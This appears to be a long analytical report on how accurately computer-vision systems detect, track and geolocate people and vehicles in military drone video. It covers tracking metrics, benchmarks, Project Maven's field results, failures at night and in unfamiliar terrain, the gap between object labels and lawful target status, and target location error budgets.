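TP is the number of correct boxes, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false alarms. For each correct box, TPA is the number of correct boxes that share its track number and its object. FNA counts the object's other labelled boxes, which the tracker missed or gave another number. FPA counts the track's other boxes, which lie on a different object or on nothing. The program repeats the calculation at 19 overlap thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and averages the results.

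Three invented cases show how the scores differ. In each, every box is perfectly placed and the only fault is in the numbering.

| What happens | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck, in view for 100 frames, gets a new number halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two trucks, both in view for 100 frames, exchange numbers halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One truck leaves after 50 frames, and another arrives and takes over its number for 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

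The last case is the dangerous one for anyone following a suspect's truck, yet it gets a perfect MOTA score. As Luiten and colleagues explain, MOTA counts a switch only when an object's number changes, not when a number moves to a different object. IDF1 and HOTA both penalise the error, but neither overall score distinguishes it from the harmless new number in the top row. Association precision, a component of HOTA, does distinguish them. It is TPA ÷ (TPA + FPA) averaged over the correct boxes, and it equals 1 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row.

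### Eleven trackers on the same video

In *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 trackers on DynUAV, a collection of 42 drone videos that they released in March 2026. They flew a small commercial drone at 80 to 120 metres over campuses, city streets and roads, sometimes at night. They made it circle, rotate, zoom and change speed because earlier collections came mostly from drones that hovered or cruised. The videos average 1,828 frames, about a minute at 30 frames a second. Annotators drew 1.7 million boxes around objects in eight classes, including excavators, bulldozers and cranes as well as cars and pedestrians.

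All 11 trackers received boxes from the same detector, so differences in their results come from the tracking methods. ByteTrack and OC-SORT link boxes by position and movement. Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT, StrongSORT, AdapTrack and TrackTrack also compare the objects' appearance. DiffMOT predicts movement with a diffusion model, a type of neural network better known for generating images. BoostTrack raises the scores of doubtful detections to recover missed objects, U2MOT estimates how uncertain each match is, and Path-Consistency is trained without identity labels.

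Here are five of them, tested on seven videos that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training.

| Tracker | False alarms | Misses | Identity switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongSORT | 24,965 | 57,302 | 1,394 | 68.18 | 71.21 | 60.87 |
| AdapTrack | 21,489 | 62,181 | 583 | 67.96 | 73.26 | 62.33 |
| TrackTrack | 15,617 | 71,034 | 256 | 66.95 | 74.81 | 62.74 |
| ByteTrack | 18,935 | 75,152 | 3,136 | 63.03 | 60.78 | 53.59 |
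| U2MOT | 20,087 | 91,359 | 6,452 | 55.16 | 58.92 | 51.47 |

StrongSORT had the highest MOTA of the 11 trackers, although it made more than five times as many identity switches as TrackTrack, which came fifth. StrongSORT scored higher because it missed 13,732 fewer of the roughly 263,000 labelled boxes in the test videos, which outweighed its 9,348 extra false alarms and 1,138 extra switches. Switches made up only 1.7 per cent of StrongSORT's errors, and removing them all would have raised its MOTA by about half a point.

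StrongSORT might well be the better choice for counting vehicles on a road. I expect TrackTrack, which leads on both IDF1 and HOTA, to be safer for following one car away from a house.

Aligning the frames to correct for camera movement cut identity switches from 1,123 to 583 for AdapTrack and from 439 to 256 for TrackTrack, with the biggest gains in the videos where the camera moved most.

MOTA is still a headline figure. *EECTracker* (Chu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on tracking drone swarms from the air, summarises its progress as gains in MOTA and IDF1.

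### What an analyst needs to know

For an analyst deciding whether to rely on an alert, one of the most useful figures is the number of false alarms per hour on ordinary footage, most of which contains no target. Jafari and colleagues measured something close to this on 4,200 frames with no people in them. At a setting meant to avoid misses, their detector produced 0.34 false detections per frame, or about ten per second at 30 frames a second. Adding a program that checks whether the object moves like a human halved the rate. When the researchers let the software select targets automatically on such footage, it locked on to something that wasn't a person about 720 times an hour, a rate that nobody could have worked out from an average precision of 0.694. This failure doesn't arise in normal use, because the operator picks the person to follow.

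Luiten and colleagues suggest that finding every object matters more in surveillance than avoiding extra detections, because human observers can easily ignore these. How easily they can do so depends on how many there are. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass a camera and 2 of them are of interest. The software flags 90 per cent of the vehicles of interest and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average, that gives 1.8 true alerts and about 40 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of the alerts are correct. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would raise the number of true alerts only to 2 and leave the 40 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the false alerts to about 2.

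On a test set with 1,000 vehicles of each kind, the same detector would give 900 true alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 98 per cent. The proportion of targets in the footage also affects confidence scores. If scores are calibrated, about nine in ten alerts scored 0.9, for example, are correct. Developers can adjust the scores until this holds on their test footage, but the adjustment fails if targets are much rarer where the software is used.

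Analysts also need to know how soon a detector reports an object after it appears. Average precision barely reflects this because it treats each frame as a separate picture. If a car is in view for ten seconds, a detector that finds it in every other frame, starting almost at once, can score the same as one that finds it only in the last five seconds. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's output. The mean average precision (mAP) fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of average delay rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8.

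Delay means little without a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged everything would have no delay at all. *CaTDet* (2018) compared detectors at equal precision. Mao and colleagues found a flaw in this. More confident detections late in an object's appearance raise precision, which allows a lower threshold, which makes the first detection seem earlier. They instead fixed the number of false alarms per real object, at six levels from 0.1 to 3.2, and combined the six delays into one figure:

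average delay = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ (D + 1)) − 1

D is the mean delay in frames at each level. The formula gives most weight to short delays, on the reasoning that the difference between no delay and one frame matters more than the difference between 14 frames and 15. It also stops counting at 30 frames, which suits a self-driving car. A surveillance analyst would want to know about a truck that went unnoticed for a minute, so the plain delay at the threshold in use would be more useful.

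### What a fair test requires

Most accuracy scores are calculated by frame, but analysts look for events, such as a truck arriving or a person leaving a house. Suppose nine trucks are each in view for a minute and a tenth crosses a gap between buildings in three seconds. Software that finds the nine and misses the tenth has a recall of over 99 per cent by frame and 90 per cent by event. Counting by frame can also exaggerate false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a shadow that triggers the detector for a minute produces 1,800 false boxes, but perhaps only one alert. A test should therefore report both counts and state how the software groups boxes into alerts.

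DIVA, a programme run by IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, scored activities in this way. Its software searched security-camera video for more than 30 activities, such as loading a heavy object into a vehicle. According to AFCEA's *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors*, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent rose from about 25 per cent after the first phase to 70 per cent near the end of the four-year programme. The meaning of the false-alarm rate depends on what it is a percentage of. If it was a percentage of time, the software would produce 72 seconds of false alerts an hour for each activity, or 36 minutes across 30 activities if none of them overlapped. The programme's manager wanted to cut false alarms by another factor of ten.

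Test footage should come from places and seasons that are absent from the training data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if developers split one flight between training and testing, they test the detector on almost the same images it was trained on. Even with a proper split, the score can overstate how well a detector works on real footage. Jafari and colleagues trained a standard detector, YOLOv8n, that scored 0.886 on composite clips with new backgrounds but 0.103 on real drone images that were not in its training data. The people in the real images were mostly smaller, which probably explains part of the drop.

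A test must also contain enough events. If it contains ten and the software finds nine, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 per cent to nearly 100. Targets of military interest are rare, so collecting enough footage of them is likely to be the most expensive part of a test, and testers may have to stage some events. They also need many hours of uneventful footage to measure false alarms.

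The labels need checking too, because every score is measured against them. DynUAV's annotators worked in three stages, including a review by colleagues and a final correction. They began labelling an object only when it was fully visible, so a detector that spots half a car at the edge of the frame may be given a false alarm. When something hid an object, they kept drawing its box wherever they could infer its position, so a tracker that waits for the car to reappear is given misses. Both rules are reasonable, but they affect the totals. Having two people label the same footage independently would show how often humans disagree. A difference between two detectors that is smaller than that disagreement is weak evidence that one is better.

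A human baseline makes a detector's score easier to interpret. Annotators can pause, zoom and rewind, but an analyst watching a live feed cannot, so a detector that finds 80 per cent of the targets the annotators found might do better or worse than the analyst it assists. Evaluators can compare the two by having working analysts watch the same footage at normal speed and scoring them by the same rules. Testing whether analysts do better with the software than without it requires a separate experiment.

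An overall average can hide the conditions in which a system fails. Ye and colleagues counted identity switches in each video and found the most at an overpass and a busy campus entrance, and far fewer in sparse traffic. They had no footage of extreme weather, because flying in it was unsafe. A military test would need separate results for day and night, daylight and infrared cameras, steep and shallow viewing angles, and objects of different sizes in pixels.

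### Rating the video itself

Results also depend on the quality of the video, which analysts rate by what they can do with it. For still images, they use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0, for a useless image, to 9. IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) links each level to the smallest detail visible on the ground. Level 6 corresponds to 40 to 75 centimetres, and level 9 to less than 10 centimetres.

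Movement in video can make an object easier or harder to interpret. *Developing an Interpretability Scale for Motion Imagery* (Irvine, Aviles and colleagues, 2007) therefore studied how target motion, camera motion and frame rate affected people's ratings, and proposed a scale based on tasks that involve movement. The scale now in use, Video-NIIRS (V-NIIRS), has nine levels and covers seven subject areas. Analysts rate a clip by the hardest task it would let them do.

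Studies published by SPIE, a society for optics and imaging, found that heavier compression lowered the V-NIIRS rating. Reducing the frame rate from 60 to as low as 7.5 frames a second made no statistically significant difference to the rating, as long as it added no compression faults. Another SPIE study covered cameras viewing a scene at a shallow angle, where the near side is much sharper than the far side. It recommended rating the clip near its centre and accounting for the direction the target faces.

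Rating by hand is slow, and automating it is difficult. For still images, a standard equation estimates the rating from the sensor's resolution, sharpness and noise, but a later SPIE abstract notes that many tactical video cameras do not supply those figures. *On the Development of a Classification Based Automated Motion Imagery Interpretability Prediction* (Chen, Chen and Blasch, 2020) estimated V-NIIRS from small blocks of the video, with average errors of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 of a level. A rating can also be included with the footage, since the standard data formats for military video have a set of fields for interpretability and quality, listed in a 2023 form from JITC, the Pentagon's interoperability testers.

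V-NIIRS describes what a person can see, and a detector may respond differently. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) noted that nobody knew whether human and computer recognition were similar at all. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) notes that the quality measures used to develop video compression were designed around human viewers, not to predict how well a detector will work. Frame rate is a likely example of the difference. People's ratings held up at 7.5 frames a second, whereas ordinary trackers struggle at about five, the rate that Kostiv and colleagues had to work with. A tester can use V-NIIRS to describe the footage, but has to measure the detector separately at each level.

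## How accurate are current systems, and where do they fail?

Researchers usually test aerial detectors on two public image datasets, VisDrone and AI-TOD-v2. VisDrone has about 10,000 drone images, with labels for ten classes of people and vehicles. AI-TOD-v2 has 28,036 aerial images containing 752,745 objects in eight classes, including vehicles, ships and people. Its objects average 12.7 pixels across, and none is larger than 64 pixels.

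*Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the highest overall scores so far on both datasets. Most DETR-type detectors discard the network's most detailed layer of features to save computation, but the paper's program, ReDHF, uses it. The table gives ReDHF's ten-threshold average precision (AP), out of 100. Size is the square root of the area of an object's box, and the size bands for AI-TOD-v2 follow *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026).

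| Collection | Object size (pixels) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| AI-TOD-v2 | 2–8 | 20.8 |
| AI-TOD-v2 | 8–16 | 35.9 |
| AI-TOD-v2 | 16–32 | 39.8 |
| AI-TOD-v2 | 32–64 | 47.4 |
| VisDrone | under 32 | 33.1 |
| VisDrone | 32–96 | 51.0 |
| VisDrone | over 96 | 63.1 |

Much of the shortfall in ReDHF's scores comes from how tightly its boxes fit, which an analyst may not care about. With a single overlap threshold of 0.5, its overall score rises from 40.6 to 64.0 on VisDrone and from 35.7 to 70.2 on AI-TOD-v2. An AP of 33.1 on small objects therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds a third of them. Detectors have also improved a great deal on the smallest objects. DetectoRS, an older detector in the same comparison, scored 0.1 on objects of 2 to 8 pixels.

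This accuracy comes with slower processing. The best version of ReDHF took about three-quarters of a second per VisDrone image on a Tesla V100, an older data-centre graphics card. It would run faster on newer hardware, but that card could process only one or two frames from each second of video.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little. Wang and colleagues built their best version of ReDHF on an existing detector, Dome-DETR-L, which scored 34.6 on AI-TOD-v2 in their tests. The same detector scored 31.4 when Zhang and colleagues ran it on images 640 pixels across instead of 800. That 3.2-point gap is nearly three times the 1.1 points that ReDHF added.

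The VisDrone figures in the table also come from validation images, which developers can consult while adjusting a detector. *FSDC-DETR* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports results on the official test images, where its detector scored 31.1 overall and 21.0 on small objects. The test images seem to be harder. Another detector, D-FINE-L, scored 26.1 on them, compared with 27.7 on the validation images in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even though Liu and colleagues gave it larger images.

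### A person seen from altitude

In the earlier example of a drone viewing the ground at a slant from 5,000 metres up, a standing person was 16 pixels tall with a 1-degree field of view and 3 pixels tall with a 5-degree one. A standing person is about a third as wide as they are tall, so their size by the table's measure is about 9 pixels in the narrower view and 2 in the wider one.

At the wider zoom, the person is as small as the smallest objects in AI-TOD-v2, and a single-frame detector will probably miss them. At the closer zoom, they are in the 8-to-16-pixel band, where the best detector scored 35.9. But that score is an average over eight classes, and people are harder to detect than most. Zhang and colleagues' LiG-DETR scored 34.5 for vehicles in AI-TOD-v2 and 22.3 for people.

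VisDrone separates pedestrians, who are standing or walking, from people in other postures. LiG-DETR scored 34.9 for pedestrians and 27.5 for the other group. Posture is not the only difference between the groups, because some people in the second are riding bicycles or motorcycles, which may partly hide them. But a person who is crouching, lying down or wounded would belong to the lower-scoring group.

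The operator would have to narrow the view to about 0.3 degrees to bring the standing person up to 32 pixels, where VisDrone's middle band begins. The picture would then be about 50 metres wide. The detector would do better on that person but would miss anyone outside the frame.

Detectors small enough for a cheap onboard computer do much worse. Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search*, tested versions of YOLOX-Nano, one of the lightest detectors in use. About 69 per cent of the objects in VisDrone's validation images cover less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. For objects smaller than a 16-by-16-pixel square, the lightweight model's average precision (AP) was only about 2 out of 100. Adding a more detailed layer of features raised the score for small objects by 31 per cent, but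 from a low base.

### Answering questions about aerial video

Boxes and labels leave most of the interpretation to the analyst. A vision-language model can in principle do more, by answering questions about a whole clip. *RSVideo* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability, RSVideo-Bench, with 2,731 questions about drone and satellite video. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent.

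The best of 26 open models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 40.63 per cent after Zhou and colleagues trained it on similar questions, up from 35.30 per cent as released. Without the extra training, the proprietary models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 40.34 per cent and 39.95 per cent. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do considerably better, but nobody appears to have published their scores on this test.

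| Kind of question | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B as released |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of scene or viewpoint it is | 67.9% | 63.7% |
| What an event or hazard is | 59.1% | 54.8% |
| What actions take place, and how often | 41.2% | 35.3% |
| Which objects there are, how many and where | 40.1% | 33.4% |
| Where and when an event happens | 39.7% | 35.6% |
| How things change over a longer period | 34.9% | 28.5% |
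| Whether it is the same target, or the same relation, throughout | 27.9% | 22.8% |

The models were best at questions that a single picture can often answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained on their questions. It scored 36.6 per cent with the full video, 33.2 per cent with one random frame and 23.5 per cent with no pictures. One frame was enough for about four-fifths of its lead over guessing. Questions about actions depended more on the video, and their score fell from 35.7 per cent with the full video to 27.0 per cent with one frame.

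The last row of the table includes recognising a target after something has hidden it, which an analyst following a car often has to do. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 8 points above chance in that row. Aerial footage seems to be a large part of the problem, because the models Zhou and colleagues compared averaged 69.7 per cent on a test with ordinary video and 29.0 per cent on their aerial test.

### Maven's figures from the field

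According to *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), a Defense One report republished by Government Executive, Project Maven's first algorithm was correct about 60 per cent of the time a few days into its trial and about 80 per cent after just over a week. The software was labelling people, cars and types of building in video from a ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed place in the Middle East.

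The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals missing from some of the earlier footage. The team had updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. The 80 per cent figure was therefore the software's accuracy in one place, after the developers had adjusted it to that place. The article doesn't explain whether the figure was the share of boxes labelled correctly or the share of objects found.

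*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a later and much less flattering account of Maven, a history by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. According to the book, special operations troops in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, but more than half its detections were still wrong, which would mean a precision below 50 per cent. The two accounts may describe different places, software versions or measures, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. But the 2017 figure came out while the programme's head was promoting an early success, and Manson had interviewed people who worked on or used the system. Her account is a reason not to treat 80 per cent as typical of Maven's early performance.

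The other widely repeated comparison is from 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. By then Maven combined satellite images and video with radar and infrared data, and looked for military equipment such as aircraft and tanks. Both the images and the task had changed since 2017, so the figures do not show that Maven got worse.

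The two percentages in the summary don't show how much better people are at watching drone video. The summary doesn't report how many false alarms people and the software each raised, or how long each took. Less accurate software could still be useful if it searched a hundred times as much imagery and people had time to check the results.

Both figures are now out of date, and there seems to be no newer official one. Kraus writes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Jon Bateman, interviewing Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government would not explain how the main military AI systems work, or whether they work at all. Outsiders can test the public detectors but cannot check how much better or worse the military ones are.

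### How accurate are people?

Few published studies measure how well analysts identify objects in drone video. The 84 per cent figure is probably the best known, but it doesn't cover drone video alone. The prison experiments that RAND cited measured whether guards noticed an event, not whether they could tell a rifle from a shovel at 16 pixels.

People miss things that software finds. Kraus relates an incident from Manson's book in which several people were screening the video during a live American raid, and an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen. A single success doesn't give an error rate, but it suggests that people and software make different mistakes. If so, together they could find more than either alone, even if the software scores lower, as long as the analysts keep looking for themselves.

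### Small, hidden and blurred objects

Most misses in aerial images occur because the object covers too few pixels, so the network's coarser grids blend it with the background. The operator may then see no box, a loose box, or a box that appears and disappears from frame to frame as its score crosses the confidence threshold.

Occlusion, where something hides all or part of an object, causes similar trouble. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists dense occlusion and large differences in size among the main difficulties in detecting small objects from drones. If a tree hides 60 per cent of a car, the software may draw a tight box round the visible part. That box has an overlap score of only 0.4 against a label that covers the whole car, so a test at the usual threshold counts both a miss and a false alarm, even though an analyst would still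 see a box on the car.

Crowding also affects accuracy on large objects. Wang and colleagues split VisDrone's validation images into a sparse half and a dense half. The smallest version of their detector scored 63.1 on large objects in the sparse half and 55.6 in the dense half, but did about equally well on small objects in both. A likely reason for the drop is that vehicles partly cover one another, though crowded images may differ in other ways too.

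Blur spreads an object's light over neighbouring pixels. If a camera with a 5-degree field of view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide turns at 1 degree per second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears everything by about 4 pixels. That is slightly more than the height of the standing person in the earlier example, but a car 20 pixels long remains recognisable. Zooming in to 1 degree doesn't make the person easier to recognise, because the smear grows to 19 pixels as the person grows to 16. A steadier camera or a shorter exposure would help, but a shorter exposure collects less light, so it is harder to use at night.

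### Weather, night and infrared

Zhang and colleagues tested how well detectors perform in conditions missing from their training data. They sorted VisDrone's labelled images by weather and light, trained 14 detectors on only the 2,030 cloudy images, and tested them on the rest. These are the results for their own detector, LiG-DETR.

| Test images | Number of images | AP, all objects | AP, small | AP, large |
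|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 1,016 | 34.8 | 23.6 | 59.4 |
| Rainy | 45 | 32.4 | 14.6 | 75.8 |
| Dusk | 711 | 30.2 | 18.9 | 60.0 |
| Sunny | 2,201 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 49.3 |
| Foggy | 734 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 52.1 |
| Night | 1,892 | 22.0 | 9.7 | 45.7 |

At night, the score for small objects fell by 59 per cent and the score for large ones by 23 per cent. A large vehicle still has an outline and headlights, but a small object that was only a few low-contrast pixels by day may be indistinguishable from noise. The result for rain is weak evidence because it is based on 45 images.

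LiG-DETR did worse on the sunny images than on those taken at dusk, although sunlight usually gives a clear picture, so light and weather cannot explain all the differences in accuracy between the six groups. Harsh shadows may be part of the reason, but the groups also show different places, and probably differ in camera height and mixture of traffic. Filming the same streets from the same height in each condition would better isolate the effect of light and weather.

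The ranking of detectors also changed after dark. On cloudy images, the smaller YOLOv13-L scored 31.9, while RF-DETR-L, the detector on which Zhang and colleagues built LiG-DETR, scored 29.5. At night, YOLOv13-L scored 13.5 and RF-DETR-L scored 19.5. A buyer who compared the two only by day would have chosen the worse one for night work. RF-DETR-L may have done better at night because it starts from a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of pictures.

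These night images come from ordinary cameras, so the results do not apply to infrared. An infrared camera records heat, so a person or a running engine can stand out against cool ground even in complete darkness. The contrast shrinks when the ground is about as warm as the person, as it may be after a hot day. Infrared images also lack colour and familiar shading, so a detector trained on daylight images generally needs infrared examples too. Much military video is infrared, so the standard scores do not cover a large part of military use.

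### Unfamiliar places and rare objects

Detectors learn the background along with the object. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, Maven models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also reports that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere.

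In a new place, an unfamiliar animal or bush may set off a false alarm, while a familiar object against an unfamiliar background may go undetected. The analyst can see a false alarm, but a miss leaves nothing on the screen. A unit that has just moved could therefore notice more false alarms without noticing how much the software now misses. To measure the misses, people have to label a sample of local video and score the software against their labels, as Maven's developers had to do in some form when they retuned it in 2017.

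Current systems also do badly at detecting objects with few training examples. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, which are easy to collect for cars but hard to collect for an unusual missile launcher. In VisDrone, LiG-DETR scored 64.4 for cars and 18.7 for awning-tricycles (three-wheelers with a canopy). Rarity only partly explains the gap, because LiG-DETR scored 56.2 for buses, which are also uncommon in VisDrone but are large and distinctive. Awning-tricycles are small and look much like ordinary tricycles, so the software can find one and still mislabel it.

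Detectors can also fail when familiar objects look different. Maven's algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. VisDrone and AI-TOD-v2 are of little use for measuring such problems, because they mainly show civilian objects and don't label camouflage or decoys. Camouflage should mostly cause misses, while decoys should mostly cause false alarms. False alarms from decoys are harder to correct than those from bushes, because decoys are meant to fool people as well.

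### Object type and lawful status

Even a perfect score on VisDrone would show only that the software can tell a truck from a bus. None of these tests measures whether somebody may lawfully attack the truck. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may target enemy fighters, but may target civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The software could correctly label any of these people "person", with the same confidence score.

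Legal status can also change while the label stays the same. A truck carrying ammunition may be a lawful target in the morning and take a family to market in the afternoon. Someone who drops a rifle and raises their hands to surrender is labelled "person" both before and after. More detailed classes help only a little. A label such as "armed person" describes what someone is carrying, and in many places civilians carry guns to protect their homes or livestock.

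A correct label is stronger evidence of a military target when the object is military equipment. Civilians don't drive tanks, for example, although a tank may belong to friendly forces or be a wreck. The same detector may therefore be far more useful for targeting in one war than in another. Maven was helping to look for Russian military equipment in Ukraine, but in Somalia it was finding people and vehicles, and its labels were very little help in identifying which of them were fighters.

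To judge a person's status from video, an analyst usually has to work out what the person is doing and follow them long enough to be sure it is the same person. Vision-language models did badly at both tasks, among others, in RSVideo-Bench. Even if newer models do much better, aerial video often doesn't reveal a person's intentions. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and the video may not show enough for anyone to tell.

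### Correcting errors with other evidence

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that nobody is supposed to attack on the strength of one detection. Maven also uses radar, satellite images, mobile phone locations and social media posts, and its map marks schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. Analysts know the history of a place and can reject a label that makes no sense there. So even if a detector is wrong a third of the time, the whole system might be wrong much less often.

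In a hypothetical case, a video detector and a radar each detect 90 per cent of missile launchers and mistake 10 per cent of other large vehicles for launchers. If their errors are independent, combining them gives these results.

| Rule | Launchers found | Other vehicles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor alone | 90% | 10% |
| Alert if both respond | 81% | 1% |
| Alert if at least one responds | 99% | 19% |

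Requiring both sensors to respond cuts false alarms to a tenth of their previous number. This is a valuable reduction because ordinary trucks vastly outnumber launchers, but the system also misses almost twice as many launchers. A commander about to attack a launcher should prefer this stricter rule, though an analyst searching for launchers might prefer the looser one.

But the errors are often not independent. A good decoy may deceive both sensors, and an analyst who sees the software's label before looking at the video is not an independent check. If both sensors always made the same mistakes, adding the second would leave the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent. Real systems are probably somewhere between these two cases, but there seem to be no public figures that show where.

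Video alone often cannot settle a target's status, but other sources can help. An intercepted call or a phone's location may connect a truck to an armed group. But the phone's owner may have lent or sold it, so its location doesn't establish where the owner is. The analyst also has to be sure that both pieces of evidence concern the same truck. If the phone signal and the video detection are 50 metres apart on the map, they may belong to different vehicles.

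## How accurately can a detected object be placed on the map?

A detection gives an object's position in the image. Geolocation converts that position into ground coordinates, and the distance between those coordinates and the object's true location is the target location error. This error can be under a metre for a small drone flying low over well-mapped ground, and tens of metres for an aircraft looking at a slant from several kilometres away.

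### From a box to a coordinate

*Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software for a small search drone calculates a detected object's location. The software first picks one pixel to represent the object, in this case the centre of the box around it. It then works out the camera's position and direction from the drone's position and tilt, and the direction of the gimbal (the motorised camera mount), when the camera took that frame. Next, it projects a line from the camera through the pixel and finds where the line meets a terrain model, a digital map of ground height. The latitude, longitude and height of that point become the object's coordinates.

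Military video carries most of the necessary data alongside the picture. The standard fields include the time; the aircraft's position, heading, pitch and roll; and the camera's field of view and its angles relative to the aircraft. They can also include the distance to the ground and coordinates for the centre of the frame. The terrain model comes from a separate source.

### How small errors grow

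Suppose a drone is 5 kilometres from a truck, measured along the line of sight, and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizon. If the recorded direction is 1 milliradian (about 0.06 degrees) too far to one side, the computed point moves 5 metres sideways. The same error up or down moves it 10 metres towards or away from the drone, because the line of sight meets the ground at a slant. If the terrain model is 10 metres too low, the computed point falls 17 metres beyond the truck, because the line continues past the truck before it meets the model's surface.

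error across the line of sight = R × Δθ

error along it = R × Δθ ÷ sin φ

error from height = Δh ÷ tan φ

R is the distance to the target, Δθ the angular error in radians, φ the camera's angle below the horizon and Δh the error in height. The table applies these formulas at a distance of 5 kilometres.

| Camera angle below the horizon | 1 milliradian, across | 1 milliradian, along | 10 m height error |
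|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight down) | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| 60° | 5 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 30° | 5 m | 10 m | 17 m |
| 10° | 5 m | 29 m | 57 m |

The fit of the box matters much less. With the 5-degree field of view and 1,920-pixel picture used earlier, 1 milliradian is about 22 pixels, so a box 3 pixels too far to one side moves the point by only 0.7 metres. Loose boxes therefore add little location error, even though they greatly reduce a detector's average precision.

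The height of the object matters more. *Multi-Cue Vehicle Detection for Semantic Video Compression in Georegistered Aerial Videos* (Al-Shakarji, Bunyak and colleagues, 2019) explains that projecting a picture onto a flat ground plane displaces anything above the plane in proportion to its height. The centre of a box round a truck 3 metres tall is about 1.5 metres above the ground, which puts the computed point 2.6 metres too far away. The terrain model that Russell Bernal and colleagues used describes bare earth, without buildings or trees. With such a model, a man on a 10-metre roof would appear 17 metres beyond his true position, possibly in the next house.

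Terrain data can also be too coarse or too old. The American elevation data in that model have one height for every 1 to 10 metres of ground, depending on the area, so they can miss a narrow gully or a sharp ridge. A new embankment, quarry or heap of rubble will be missing until somebody surveys the area again. Errors can also arise because satellite navigation measures height from an idealised ellipsoid, while most maps measure it from sea level. In many places the two heights differ by tens of metres. Where they differ by 30 metres, software that confused them would misplace the truck by 52 metres.

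Clock offsets cause errors when the aircraft or camera is moving. If the drone flies at 70 metres a second and its position data lag the video by a tenth of a second, the computed point is off by 7 metres. If the camera is turning sideways at 1 degree a second and its angle data lag by the same time, the point is off by 9 metres. Both errors disappear when a small drone hovers with its camera still, so a test under those conditions would miss them.

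### Circular error and target location error

Circular error at 90 per cent probability (CE90) is the usual measure of uncertainty in a horizontal position. It is the radius of a circle that should contain the true position nine times out of ten. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) pairs it with a linear error for height and combines the two in a spherical error, all at 90 per cent.

This invented error budget lists how much each source contributes to the location error for the truck 5 kilometres away. The contributions are standard deviations, and the sources are independent.

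| Source | Size | Across | Along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera direction | 1 milliradian | 5.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Aircraft's horizontal position | 2 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Height of aircraft and terrain combined | 5 m | 0 m | 8.7 m |
| Total | | 5.4 m | 13.4 m |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the errors are normally distributed, these totals give a CE90 of about 23 metres. Looking straight down from the same distance would reduce it to about 12 metres.

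The same errors could also be described as "11 metres", because half of the computed positions would fall within 11 metres of the truck. This 50 per cent measure is called circular error probable, and the Air Force guide notes that it is used for some weapons. An accuracy figure in metres is therefore hard to interpret unless its probability is also given.

American forces sort coordinates into six categories of target location error, based on the 90 per cent figure.

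| Category | Target location error |
|---|---|
| I | 0–6 m |
| II | 7–15 m |
| III | 16–30 m |
| IV | 31–91 m |
| V | 92–305 m |
| VI | over 305 m |

The slanted view of the truck falls in Category III and the overhead view in Category II. Even if a category is correct, about one position in ten lies outside the stated distance, or about 100 a day for a system that produced 1,000 coordinates a day.

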